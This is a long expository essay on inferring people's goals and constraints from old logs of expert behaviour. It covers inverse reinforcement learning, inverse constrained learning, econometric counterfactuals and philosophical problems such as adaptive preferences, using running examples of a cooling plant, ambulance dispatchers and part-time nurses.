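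Their method compares each demonstration with alternatives that the person could surely have produced, such as versions that are slightly noisier or that use fewer or steadier joystick commands. Most of these spill more coffee, so the robot infers that the person was trying not to spill it. Ten students taught a real arm three tasks, and the method recovered their goals more accurately than one that assumed they could demonstrate anything. However, the experimenters had designed every task so that the students couldn't show what they wanted, which was bound to put the other method at a disadvantage.

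The two papers' results on confidence also conflict. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, too small a menu made the robot overconfident when the best option was open to the person, and too large a menu made it underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey prove the opposite for a person who makes no mistakes. Allowing for mistakes doesn't obviously resolve the conflict, because Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations of people who make mistakes agree with their proof.

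The advice on which reward the robot learns conflicts less than it seems to. A large menu suits cases where people could do what they wanted, because everything they passed over is then evidence about their goals, while a small menu suits cases where something stopped them. After a ban, the small menu is safer for any option the ban may have covered, but using it loses the warning about boost if the operators were free to use boost and refused.

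An observer can also keep both explanations open. Suppose an untried setting is equally likely to be worth 9 or −50, and equally likely to have been banned or allowed, whatever it is worth. The observer can rule out only one of the four combinations, that the setting was worth 9 and allowed, because operators would then have used it nearly every day. The other three remain equally likely, and the setting is worth 9 in only one of them, so the chance that it is good falls from 50% to 33%. If a copy of the permit makes the observer 95% sure of a ban, the chance falls only to 49%, because the log then provides almost no evidence about that setting. Neither figure justifies trying the setting, by the earlier calculation for a machine that a bad setting can wreck.

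### Inferring the limits instead

Another line of research takes the goal as given and infers the limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic loop. The learner computes the best policy for the known reward and compares it with the demonstrations. If the policy goes somewhere the expert never does, a constraint may be the reason, so the learner adds one. It then computes a new policy and repeats the process until the policy matches the expert's behaviour.

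In the simplest version, the learner looks for a set of forbidden states or actions $C$ that the expert never touched and that makes the log most probable:

$$P(\text{log} \mid C) = \prod_i \frac{\exp r(\tau_i)}{\sum_{\tau \text{ allowed by } C} \exp r(\tau)},$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th recorded sequence of states and actions. Forbidding something with a high reward removes a large term from the denominator, so it explains a lot. Forbidding something with a low reward explains almost nothing.

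This solves the puzzle of high and boost at the plant. If the learner is given that high is worth 9, a day on medium has a probability of 1.8% without a ban on high and 95.3% with one, so a single such day is 53 times as likely under the ban. Banning boost hardly changes any probability, because nobody would choose a setting worth −50. A learner designed to keep its list of constraints as short as possible will therefore list high and leave out boost.

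But the learner had to know that high is worth 9, which is what the owner hoped to find out. The method is more useful when the goal is known but the rules are not. A delivery driver wants to arrive soon, so a detour past an open street suggests that some rule or danger kept the driver out. An engineer can then check the inferred rules against the current ones and delete those that have lapsed.

Separating constraints from rewards also matters while a constraint is still in force. In an example from Liu and colleagues' survey, a short route through a certain place earns 10 and a longer one earns 9, yet the expert always takes the longer one. This could be because the place is off limits or because it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5. If the longer route's reward then drops to 8, a learner that inferred a penalty takes the short route, because its net reward of 8.5 is higher, while a learner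 that inferred a constraint still avoids the place. If the rule is later repealed, the engineer can delete the constraint, but a penalty is hard to find inside a learned reward.

Many sets of constraints can fit the same log. If an expert walks round the middle of a room, an obstacle there explains the detour, but the learner could also infer that every other spot where the expert never stepped was forbidden. Preferring few constraints usually resolves the ambiguity, but it risks missing real ones that the expert had no reason to test.

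The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) aims to learn a constraint at least as strict as the real one, with a level of confidence the user chooses, such as 90%. It estimates a distribution over the probability that a piece of behaviour is acceptable, then uses a low percentile of that distribution instead of its average. If the evidence amounts to eight similar expert examples and no counterexamples, the average estimate is 0.90 and the cautious one is 0.77. With 98 examples, they are 0.99 and 0.98. A small log therefore gives strict constraints and a poor policy, a sign that the user should collect more demonstrations. The owner of an old log may be unable to do that, and it is wrong to err towards strictness when the concern is obeying rules that no longer exist.

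Some methods infer the reward and the constraints together. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that this makes the ambiguity much worse, since infinitely many combinations explain the same behaviour. One approach lets the task reward depend only on features that the designer has listed and treats the rest of the inferred reward as constraint. At the plant, a designer who listed cooling and electricity would get a sensible division between reward and constraint if the permit were the only other influence. If the operators themselves also disliked the noise, the method would treat their dislike as a constraint, and removing the constraints after the permit lapsed would remove a real preference.

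### Logs made under different limits

Logs from several places or periods can supply comparisons that a single log lacks. Suppose a second plant serves a hospital, and its rules forbid the low setting but allow high. Its operators choose high over medium on 98.2% of days, which corresponds to a gap of 4. The first plant's log gives a gap of 3 between low and medium. Together, the two logs place all three settings on one scale, although no operator could choose among all three.

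The two menus must share at least one option, which here is medium. Both groups of operators must also want the same things, and neither group can have come to like whatever its own rules allowed. A hospital may value cooling more than an office block does, in which case the gap of 4 applies only to the hospital. Comparing two periods at the same plant avoids that problem, but the equipment or staff may have changed between them.

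Differences in the task also help to identify limits. If one expert's route leaves it unclear whether the top of the room is off limits, a second expert with a different destination may show that it isn't by walking through it. This works only if both experts were under the same limits. Liu and colleagues' survey treats shared and individual constraints as separate problems. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also suggest learning from several experts with different dynamics and limits, to avoid having to know all of these in advance.

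### How wrong can the model of the expert be?

Even an observer who knows which options the expert had must assume something about how goals lead to choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors in the common assumptions are harmless, given unlimited data. If the observer assumes that experts always act optimally, the method tolerates no errors. The noisy-choice model still recovers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the real expert takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. That reward is sure to rank all policies correctly, good and bad, only if the model is right about everything except possibly the value of $\beta$.

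The plant's operators meet the weaker condition if the observer uses the old menu, since they chose medium most of the time and low occasionally. They no longer meet it if the observer adds high, the best action, because they never chose it.

The 2023 paper also shows that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the observer is wrong about the dynamics or about how heavily the expert discounts the future. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a small error of this kind can lead to a large error in the reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had expected. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that the two are unrelated.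 However small the error in the dynamics or the discount rate, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

This can happen with the compressor. Suppose that under one account, each day on high loses an extra 100 and each repair gains 1,000. If the compressor breaks down after exactly 10% of days on high, the two amounts cancel and high is worth 9. If the true rate is 9%, the net effect is a loss of 10 and high is worth −1, which is less than medium. An observer who believes the rate is 10% can't reject this account from the operators' choices, and an error of one percentage point reverses the recommendation.

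Small errors in the observed behaviour can be as serious. If two settings differ in benefit by 0.01, operators choose the better one 50.25% of the time, so a slight miscount is enough to reverse the inferred order of the settings. Choosing the worse setting would sacrifice very little benefit, but the measure counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores the size of rewards. For such errors, the noisy-choice model can't guarantee that the distance will be below 1.

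These are worst-case theorems, so a single strange reward can defeat a guarantee. Skalse and Abate point out that ruling out implausible rewards in advance could restore some of the guarantees, as long as the true reward isn't ruled out too. Hardly anyone would believe that the operators wanted repairs at 1,000 apiece, so an engineer can rule that out before looking at the log. It is much harder to rule out that they disliked running the plant on high, because some operators would dislike it.

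## Which changes can be predicted from past choices

A log may be enough to predict what the plant's operators would do after a particular change, even if it isn't enough to determine what they wanted. Economists have worked on this problem for half a century because governments want to know how people will respond to untried policies.

### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, economists simulated policies with large systems of equations fitted to past data. One equation might give household spending as a function of recent income. To evaluate a tax cut, they added the extra income and read off the extra spending. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such simulations could not show what a new policy would do:

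1. The equations describe the decision rules of people and firms, who do the best they can in their situation.
2. The best rule depends on how they expect prices, taxes and incomes to behave.
3. A new policy changes how those things behave.
4. A new policy therefore changes the decision rules, and the old equations no longer hold.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for new equipment. The standard estimate treated every credit as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a stronger reason to buy now, because equipment bought at a discount will soon be worth the full price. Suppose firms already know that the credit comes and goes every other year. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, Lucas calculated that switching the credit on again would raise investment by

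$$\frac{2 + 0.14 - 0.15}{0.14 + 0.15} \approx 7$$

times as much as the standard estimate. Part of this jump arises because firms hold back in the years without the credit, knowing that it may return. For a credit that lasts one year and returns after five years on average, the ratio is about 4.5. Lucas expected more realistic delays in investment to reduce these figures somewhat.

A behavioural clone is the kind of decision rule Lucas described. Suppose a dispatcher keeps one ambulance free late on Fridays because the bars close at two. If the city moves closing time to midnight, the clone will keep following the old habit after the dispatcher has changed it.

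Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Lucas conceded that the equations forecast well in the short term and that his critique seldom affects such forecasts. Keynesian economists doubted that shifting decision rules explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and tried to test for such shifts. Lucas's remedy was to estimate how decision rules depend on policy, and to compare only policies that people know and understand. But Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the same critique applies to this remedy. One difficulty is that people who know governments change policies may already allow for a change while the old policy is in force.

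The size of the error depends on how far ahead people plan and how much the change alters what they expect, so the argument doesn't yield a general figure for it.

### More payoffs than observations

Dynamic discrete choice models are the economists' form of inverse reinforcement learning. The economist estimates the payoffs (rewards) behind the old decision rule, assumes that these stay the same, and computes the best rule for the new conditions instead of relying on the old one. As before, an unrecorded part $\varepsilon(a)$ also affects each choice.

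However long the log is, it gives too few independent choice probabilities to determine all the payoffs. With $A$ actions and $X$ states, there are $AX$ payoffs to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only $A-1$ of them are independent. That makes $(A-1)X$ in total, which is $X$ fewer than the number of payoffs. If the cooling plant has three permitted settings and a compressor that is either sound or worn, there are six payoffs and four independent probabilities.

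Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, build their results on a formula for this gap. Choose any action $J$ as a reference. For every other action $a$,

$$r_a = M_a r_J + b_a, \qquad M_a = (I - \gamma P_a)(I - \gamma P_J)^{-1}.$$

- $r_a$ and $r_J$ are columns of payoffs, with one entry for each state.
- $P_a$ and $P_J$ are tables of transition probabilities, which the economist can estimate from the log. $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $I$ the identity matrix.
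- $(I - \gamma P_J)^{-1} r_J$ is the total discounted payoff from choosing $J$ forever. Multiplying it by $(I - \gamma P_a)$ converts that total into the payoff for one step of $a$.
- $b_a$ depends only on known quantities. If the unrecorded parts follow the Gumbel distribution, $b_a = \ln p_a - M_a \ln p_J$, where $p_a$ and $p_J$ are the observed choice probabilities.

The economist can put any numbers into $r_J$, and the formula will give payoffs for the other actions that fit the log perfectly. If actions don't affect later states, $M_a$ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to $r_a - r_J = \ln(p_a/p_J)$. At the plant, this again gives a gap of 3 between medium and low, but the level of the payoffs remains unknown.

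### Predictions that don't need the missing numbers

Researchers usually assume values for $r_J$, often zero. This is harmless if all values of $r_J$ lead to the same prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues work out when that happens, assuming the discount factor and the distribution of the unrecorded parts are known.

| Change | Does the log fix the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Add a known amount to some payoffs | Yes |
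| Remove an option | Yes, if the other options keep their payoffs and transitions |
| Change some payoffs by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Change the transition probabilities | Generally not |
| Add an option | Only if its payoff is a convex combination (a weighted average) of existing ones, plus a known amount, and its transitions combine the existing ones in a matching way |

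Earlier researchers proved the results for known amounts and for transitions. Removing an option can also remove states, for example when the state records the person's last action. The prediction still works in the common case where everything else in the state changes independently of what the person does.

This is because the log determines the difference between the total payoff from always choosing $a$ and the total from always choosing $J$. Adding a known amount to the payoffs changes that difference by a calculable amount. A change in the transitions alters both totals, and calculating the new difference requires the payoffs themselves, which the log does not determine. In the old compressor example, two accounts of what the operators wanted agreed on every day in the log but disagreed once the machine stopped breaking down.

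Kalouptsidi and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a simulated firm that enters and leaves a market. The true cost of entry is 9, the firm recovers 10 when it leaves, and staying in costs a fixed 5.5 per period. A researcher would infer an entry cost of −0.5 by assuming that the firm recovers nothing when it leaves, or 113.5 by assuming that there is no fixed cost. Both sets of payoffs fit the firm's behaviour exactly. The government then offers a subsidy of either a flat 0.9 or 10% of the entry cost, which are equal at the true entry cost. The table shows the chance that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

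| Payoffs used | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.9 | Subsidy of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Assuming nothing recovered on leaving | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Assuming no fixed cost | 73.0% | 80.3% | 99.8% |

Predicting the effect of a percentage subsidy requires the entry cost itself, which the log doesn't contain. A researcher whose model has a negative entry cost would end up treating the subsidy as a small tax.

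### Why a ban is easier to impose than to lift

Imposing a ban removes an option and lifting one adds an option, so the theorem treats the two very differently. Suppose people choose among three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and their choices don't affect what happens later. Under the noisy-choice (logit) model, removing the third option leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged:

$$\frac{50}{50+30} = 62.5\%, \qquad \frac{30}{50+30} = 37.5\%.$$

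If a fourth option appears instead, it takes a share of $w/(100+w)$, where $w$ is its weight on the same scale. The log contains no information about $w$. A weight of 1 would give the option about 1%, a weight of 100 would give it half, and a weight of 9,900 would give it 99%.

An engineer with records from before the noise permit could therefore have predicted how the operators would divide their days between low and medium under the permit. Records from the permit years can't be used to predict how often the operators will choose high once the permit no longer applies, unless information from outside the log relates high to the settings they used. If the manufacturer's figures show that high is worth 4 more than medium and wears the machine no faster, the model can treat high as medium plus a known amount and predict how often the operators will choose it.

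The effect of lifting a fine is also easier to predict than the effect of lifting a ban, because people kept choosing the option despite the fine, so the log shows how much they value it. If the third option carried a fine equivalent to 2 units of payoff, its weight rises from 20 to $20e^2 \approx 148$ when the fine ends, and its share rises from 20% to 65%. The engineer still needs records in which prices or fines varied to convert dollars into units of payoff.

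Even the prediction for a removed option depends on the assumed distribution of the unrecorded parts. Suppose the three options are ambulance crews, and the first and third share a station. If the third crew goes off duty, most of its calls may pass to the first, giving shares close to 70% and 30%. The theorem rules this out because its Gumbel assumption implies that the crews are unrelated.

### Two models of American farmland

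Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues also applied the theorem to real decisions by owners of American fields, who choose each year whether to plant crops. Their data cover 515 counties from 2010 to 2013 and 132 counties from 2008 to 2013. About 85% of cropland stayed in crops the following year, while only 1.6% of fields that had gone two years without crops returned to them.

They estimated two models that differ only in how they supply the information missing from the data. The first, following earlier work by Scott, assumes that not growing crops on a field has no costs or benefits beyond the recorded returns. The second drops that assumption and uses farmland sale prices as a measure of the land's total future value to its owner.

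| | Assumed zeros | Land prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of planting an acre after a crop | $722 | $1,229 |
| Average cost after one year without crops | $2,584 | $1,119 |
| Long-run elasticity of cropland to crop returns | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Effect of a fertiliser tax on cropland | Increase | Decrease |

At this elasticity, 10% higher crop returns would eventually increase cropland by roughly 5.7%. The models' predictions agree because both models estimate the same response to recorded returns, and the policy changes only those returns.

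The fertiliser tax depends on the part that the log leaves open. A year without crops lets the soil recover and saves fertiliser, so the simulated tax raises the cost of planting after a crop by 10% of whatever a year's rest saves. In the land-price model, a rest saves about $110 an acre and the tax is $11. In the other model, a rest appears to make planting about $1,860 more expensive, so the "tax" becomes a subsidy of $186. (The formula as printed has the opposite sign, but only this version matches the description and the results.)

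The land-price model is more believable, since one year of rest is unlikely to more than triple the cost of planting. A statistical test also rejected the assumed zeros. But the 95% intervals for its two planting costs run from $804 to $2,700 and from $284 to $4,020, so the saving of $110 is very uncertain. Testing the models on held-out planting decisions wouldn't help choose between them, because the assumptions on which they differ don't affect the planting probabilities.

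### Assumptions and outside data

The agreement on crop returns relied on the assumption that each payoff was the sum of a fixed part, which depends on the field's history, and a part proportional to recorded returns. If market conditions vary enough, the log determines the second part. An economist can then predict the effects of higher returns, and also of more volatile prices, even though a change in volatility changes the transitions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that most published predictions about volatility are of this kind, and are therefore sound if the assumed form is right. That form would not fit a farmer who cares more about avoiding a ruinous year than about average returns.

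Outside data can replace the assumed values, as land prices did for the farms. But such data are rare. An ambulance service, for example, has no market price for a well-covered district. Using outside data also requires assumptions. Land prices measure an owner's expected payoffs only if the land market works well and the fields that are sold resemble the rest.

### Watching the same people in several environments

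Another option is to observe people under more than one set of conditions. Amin and Singh, among others, have shown that differences in the transitions can remove the ambiguity in inferred rewards. For example, the two accounts of the compressor agree only while one day in ten on high leads to a repair. Suppose that at a second plant only one day in fifty does. Under the first account, which gives a repair no value, a day on high is still worth 9. Under the second, which gives 4 for high and 50 for a repair, it is worth $4 + 50/50 = 5$, the same as medium. Operators choosing between medium and high would use high on 98% of days under the first account and 50% under the second.

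This works only if people at both plants want the same things and the plants differ enough. If repairs at the second plant followed 9.9% of days on high, the two accounts would predict high on 98.2% and 98.1% of days, and telling them apart would take more than 200 years of daily choices.

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, analyse this problem for firms with rivals. A firm's payoff from entering a market may depend on whether a rival is there, so the economist needs to see it respond to different rival behaviour as well as different transitions. With $M$ states, $B$ possible combinations of rival actions and no restrictions on the payoffs, the economist needs at least two sets of transition probabilities and

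$$\left\lceil \frac{MB-1}{M-1} \right\rceil$$

different rival policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. Two states and two rival actions require three policies.

Three rivals who enter with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 would satisfy that count but reveal almost nothing. In the simplest case, if the policies are ten times more alike, the economist needs about a hundred times as much data. The amount needed grows even faster if the payoff depends on what two rivals do jointly.

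Liu and Lin checked how much variation data on American Airlines and Southwest contain. Southwest was active in 95.4% of 2,204 quarterly observations on 241 routes, which left few observations without it for comparison. Even the most precisely measured contrast involving Southwest's presence had an interval about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Narrowing the interval to the width of that range would take roughly 35 times as much information.

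Old expert logs often come from environments that differ too little to be useful. For example, two hospitals count as separate environments, but they may be too similar if both follow the same national guideline.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

An economist who can't determine the payoffs from the data can still compute a range of predictions. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, search all the payoffs that fit the data and a few mild restrictions, and report the lowest and highest predictions.

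They try this on a simulated firm like the earlier one, with a subsidy of 20% of the entry cost. In the long run, the subsidy actually reduces the time the firm spends in the market by 6.4 percentage points, because cheap re-entry encourages it to leave more often. Suppose the economist knows the firm's variable profits and assumes that the firm earns nothing while out of the market and that entry and fixed costs aren't negative. The effect then lies between −12.4 points and 0. Further assumptions, chiefly that entering costs at least as much as one period's profit, narrow the range to between −12.4 and −3.4. These assumptions together show that the effect is negative and rule out the common assumption that a firm recovers nothing when it leaves.

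The same method can test a published conclusion. Das, Roberts and Tybout compared three export subsidies using data on Colombian manufacturers and found that subsidising export revenue generated the most exports per peso, followed by subsidising fixed costs and then entry costs. The 2026 study reworked the comparison for 64 knitwear producers observed from 1981 to 1991. The table gives the extra export revenue per peso of subsidy.

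| Subsidy | Mildest assumptions | With limits on costs and profits | Also assuming a constant exit payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
| Entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single value because it changes payoffs by known amounts. It ranks first once the economist adds the limits on costs and profits. To recover the original order of the other two, the economist needs the last assumption, that a firm's gain or loss from leaving the export market is the same in good times and bad. These ranges also leave out sampling error, which is large with 64 firms. In the last column, the 90% confidence interval for the entry subsidy is 5.0 to 13.6, which overlaps both of the other intervals.

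*Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing* (Budanova and Mbakop, 2026) gives a way to calculate such confidence intervals when the bounds are solutions to linear programs, as they are for the effect of some subsidies on a firm's value. If the whole interval for the lower bound is above zero, the economist can conclude, at the interval's confidence level, that the policy helps the firm under every set of payoffs that fits the data and the restrictions.

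When a ban is lifted, the width of the bounds depends on what the owner knows about the new option. In the example with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, suppose the owner is sure that the new option is better than the third and worse than the first. Its weight is then between 20 and 50, so its share will be between 17% and 33%. If the owner knows nothing about the option, the bounds on its share are 0% and 100%.

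## From past behaviour to human values

Suppose a hospital that has never let part-time nurses become ward managers now allows it. An economist predicts that 30% of the part-time nurses will apply, and 30% do. The hospital still doesn't know whether the other 70% dislike the manager's job, gave up hoping for it years ago or have never thought about it.

Anyone who infers values from an old log relies on an argument with five premises:

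1. People's choices tend to serve their values.
2. The observer knows what they could have chosen.
3. The observer knows what they believed.
4. Their values did not themselves result from the constraint.
5. The values they had then are the values that matter now.

If all five hold, the goals that best explain the log are the goals to serve today.

### Do choices serve values?

Someone who smokes every day may regret each cigarette and want to quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this case to show that a model can predict behaviour well and still miss what the person values. People also act for the sake of others. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) mentions choices made for national pride, a football team or a great-aunt, which reveal little about the chooser's own well-being. Experts act for an employer, so a dispatcher's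 log may reflect the ambulance service's goals more than the dispatcher's own.

The premise is only about a tendency, and random slips average out over a long log, but habits and temptations don't because they push many choices in the same direction. Forced choices cause a similar problem. A dispatcher with one free ambulance and two urgent calls has to pick one, even if neither seems more deserving. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) discusses such incomparable options, each better by a different standard. On one account, people cope by discarding clearly worse options and then choosing among the rest by a secondary criterion, often partly at random. If the dispatcher takes the call at the top of the screen 70% of the time, the noisy-choice formula turns this habit into a value gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in favour of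 patients at the top of the screen.

### What people could do and what they believed

As the cooling plant showed, a wrong list of options can reverse an inferred goal. Laboratory games avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the options and the payoffs. In one optimistic example, *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that choices in economic games reveal people's social preferences in fine detail, with calibrated uncertainty. The hospital's old forms are nearly as good because they listed the posts open to each nurse, but they can't show that a manager told someone not to bother applying.

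Beliefs are harder to recover than options. Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone don't determine both what a person wants and what they expect each action to lead to. Economists often assume that people's expectations are accurate, but under that assumption any false belief distorts the inferred rewards.

Evans and colleagues tried to infer beliefs, biases and preferences together. In their simulated town, a walker chooses among two donut shops, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. The walker may discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$ and steps of one day, the walker prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow (discounted values of 100 and 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.44 and 3.23).

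Suppose donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, while the cafe is worth 4 at both times. The totals are 4 for the donuts and 8 for the cafe, so the walker prefers the cafe overall. When the walker is ten steps from the donuts and twelve from the cafe, the discounted values are 0.41 and 0.59, and the walker heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, with the cafe two steps farther on, the discounted values are 7 and 2.3. A "naive" walker doesn't foresee this change and gives in, while a "sophisticated" one takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

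The algorithm starts with a range of possible walkers, who differ in tastes, beliefs, discounting, foresight and randomness. It then raises the probability of those who would have taken the observed routes. In one test, the walker ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long route. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise.

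Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe. This near-even split only weakly supports the algorithm's answer, and it doesn't support the rule that people value most whatever they choose most. When the noodle shop was closed and the walker might not have known, the walker may also have taken the long route because they set out for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. People who wrote their own explanations suggested this. A record of routes doesn't show which explanation is right, but a record of what the walker had heard about the noodle shop might.

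*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that when a person makes yes-or-no decisions by weighing one kind of mistake against another, an observer can identify the trade-off more easily if the decisions are more uncertain. For example, a doctor who treats whenever the chance of infection exceeds 20% behaves as if missing an infection were four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If every patient's chance were either 1% or 99%, the log would be compatible with any ratio from 1/99 to 99. Decisions about patients in between would show where the doctor starts to treat. However, if the doctor believed that patients with a 20% chance had a 40% chance, the ratio behind the decisions was 1.5.

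### Separating values from mistakes

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which mistakes their walkers could make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without deciding this first. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

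Any reward is compatible with any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward. If a dispatcher always sends the nearest ambulance, all of these explanations fit:

- The dispatcher wants patients to get help quickly and is good at arranging it.
- The dispatcher wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The dispatcher values each logged action for its own sake.
- The dispatcher wants patients to wait as long as possible and gets every decision wrong.

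More observations don't help, even from other environments, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward, and argue as follows:

1. A short program can derive the policy from any explanation, by applying the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself.
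2. Another short program can turn the policy into the "fixed routine" or the "own sake" explanation, so these are about as short as an explanation can be.
3. A short program can also reverse both the planner and the reward. The malicious, incompetent dispatcher is therefore about as simple as the well-meaning, competent one.
4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe every human bias in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

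The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann support the fourth with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. The third is troubling on its own, because a system that accepted the reversed explanation would keep patients waiting on the assumption that the dispatcher wants this.

Even when two explanations are "about as simple", a small difference in length can matter a lot. If reversing the signs adds ten bits to a program, a standard simplicity prior makes the reversed explanation about a thousand times less likely ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). But which explanation is shorter, and by how much, depends on the language. Engineers often write programs that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. In a language suited to this, the competent dispatcher's program would minimise waiting time, and nothing in it would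 show whether the dispatcher dislikes waiting or wants it and fails to get it.

Simplicity works well in physics, even though a physicist could divide the history of the solar system into laws and starting conditions in countless ways, including a "law" that lists every position of every planet. The argument may therefore also seem to prove too much. But an odd division matters less in physics, because two theories that predict the same orbits are equally useful for launching a probe, while two explanations that predict the same dispatching decisions can call for opposite kinds of help.

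Most other replies accept that the observer needs extra assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. For example, an engineer could assume that experienced dispatchers do better than chance at whatever they are trying to do, which rules out the malicious one.

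Another approach is to learn people's biases from tasks where their goals are known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this with neural networks as planners. Learning the biases helped a little, but the networks' inaccuracies hurt performance far more, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of human rationality did better. This result reflects the limits of 2019 networks more than a flaw in the idea. However, the approach needs tasks whose goals someone has verified, and old logs seldom come with them.

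An observer could also examine how a person reached a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and must call or fold against Bob, who has been playing confidently. She calls if she wants money and judges Bob's hand from the cards. She also calls if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges his hand from his confidence. These goals are opposites, but an observer could tell them apart by seeing whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. To do this with a human brain, someone would have to work out which activity represents the cards. A log of the screens a dispatcher opened before each decision would provide a little evidence of the same kind.

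Observers can similarly confuse bias with circumstances. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a passive observer can't distinguish a biased user of an AI system from an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled outcomes. For example, someone who gives good news double weight may look like an unbiased person who received news twice as good. Deliberately changing the environment could help tell the two users apart.

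### Values that adapt to the constraint

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour grapes*, calls this adaptive preference formation and uses it against the view that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does it no harm, because it doesn't want them. But it stopped wanting them because it couldn't have them, so its preference is a poor justification for keeping them away. A hospital makes the same mistake if it cites decades without applications from part-time nurses as proof that they don't want to be managers.

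Sen describes how the poor and the mistreated may lack the courage to desire what others desire with confidence, and cope by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". He also distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. Someone who has stopped desiring something out of hopelessness may still value it, or would value it "on serious and fearless reflection". Sen therefore accepts desires and choices as evidence of what people value, but considers that evidence systematically biased.

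Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, goes further, arguing that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She judges them against a list of central human capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be. The list includes many that women in the past have not wanted for themselves. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that Elster's concept, by contrast, refers only to how a preference was formed and not to any objective idea of well-being.

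The difference matters when interpreting a log. Suppose three part-time nurses, Ines, Ruth and Mei, asked for the same day shifts every year for ten years while the hospital's rule was in force.

- Ines still wants to be a ward manager.
- Ruth used to want the job but now thinks it is nothing but paperwork. She doesn't realise that she came to think so because she couldn't have it.
- Mei has talked to several managers and thought about the job. She knows that the rule limited her, and has concluded that she would rather work with patients anyway.

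Their logs are identical. If a system suggests the job with probability $q$ based on such a log, it is right about Ines with probability $q$ and about Mei with probability $1-q$, so for at least one of them it is right with probability at most one half. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves the same bound for any two cases that produce the same records but call for different actions. Ten more years of forms would not help, but the system could do better with reliable statements from the nurses, a justified assumption about them, or an intervention such as a job offer.

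*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) offers a way to distinguish Ruth's preference from Mei's. Ruth's preference has a covert explanation, one that works only while she is unaware of it. If she realised that she had talked herself out of the job, she would have to find another reason to avoid it or admit that she might want it. Mei knows about the rule's influence and has taken it into account. Elster calls deliberate adjustment to one's limits "character planning", and Colburn argues that it can support autonomy.

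### The objection from paternalism

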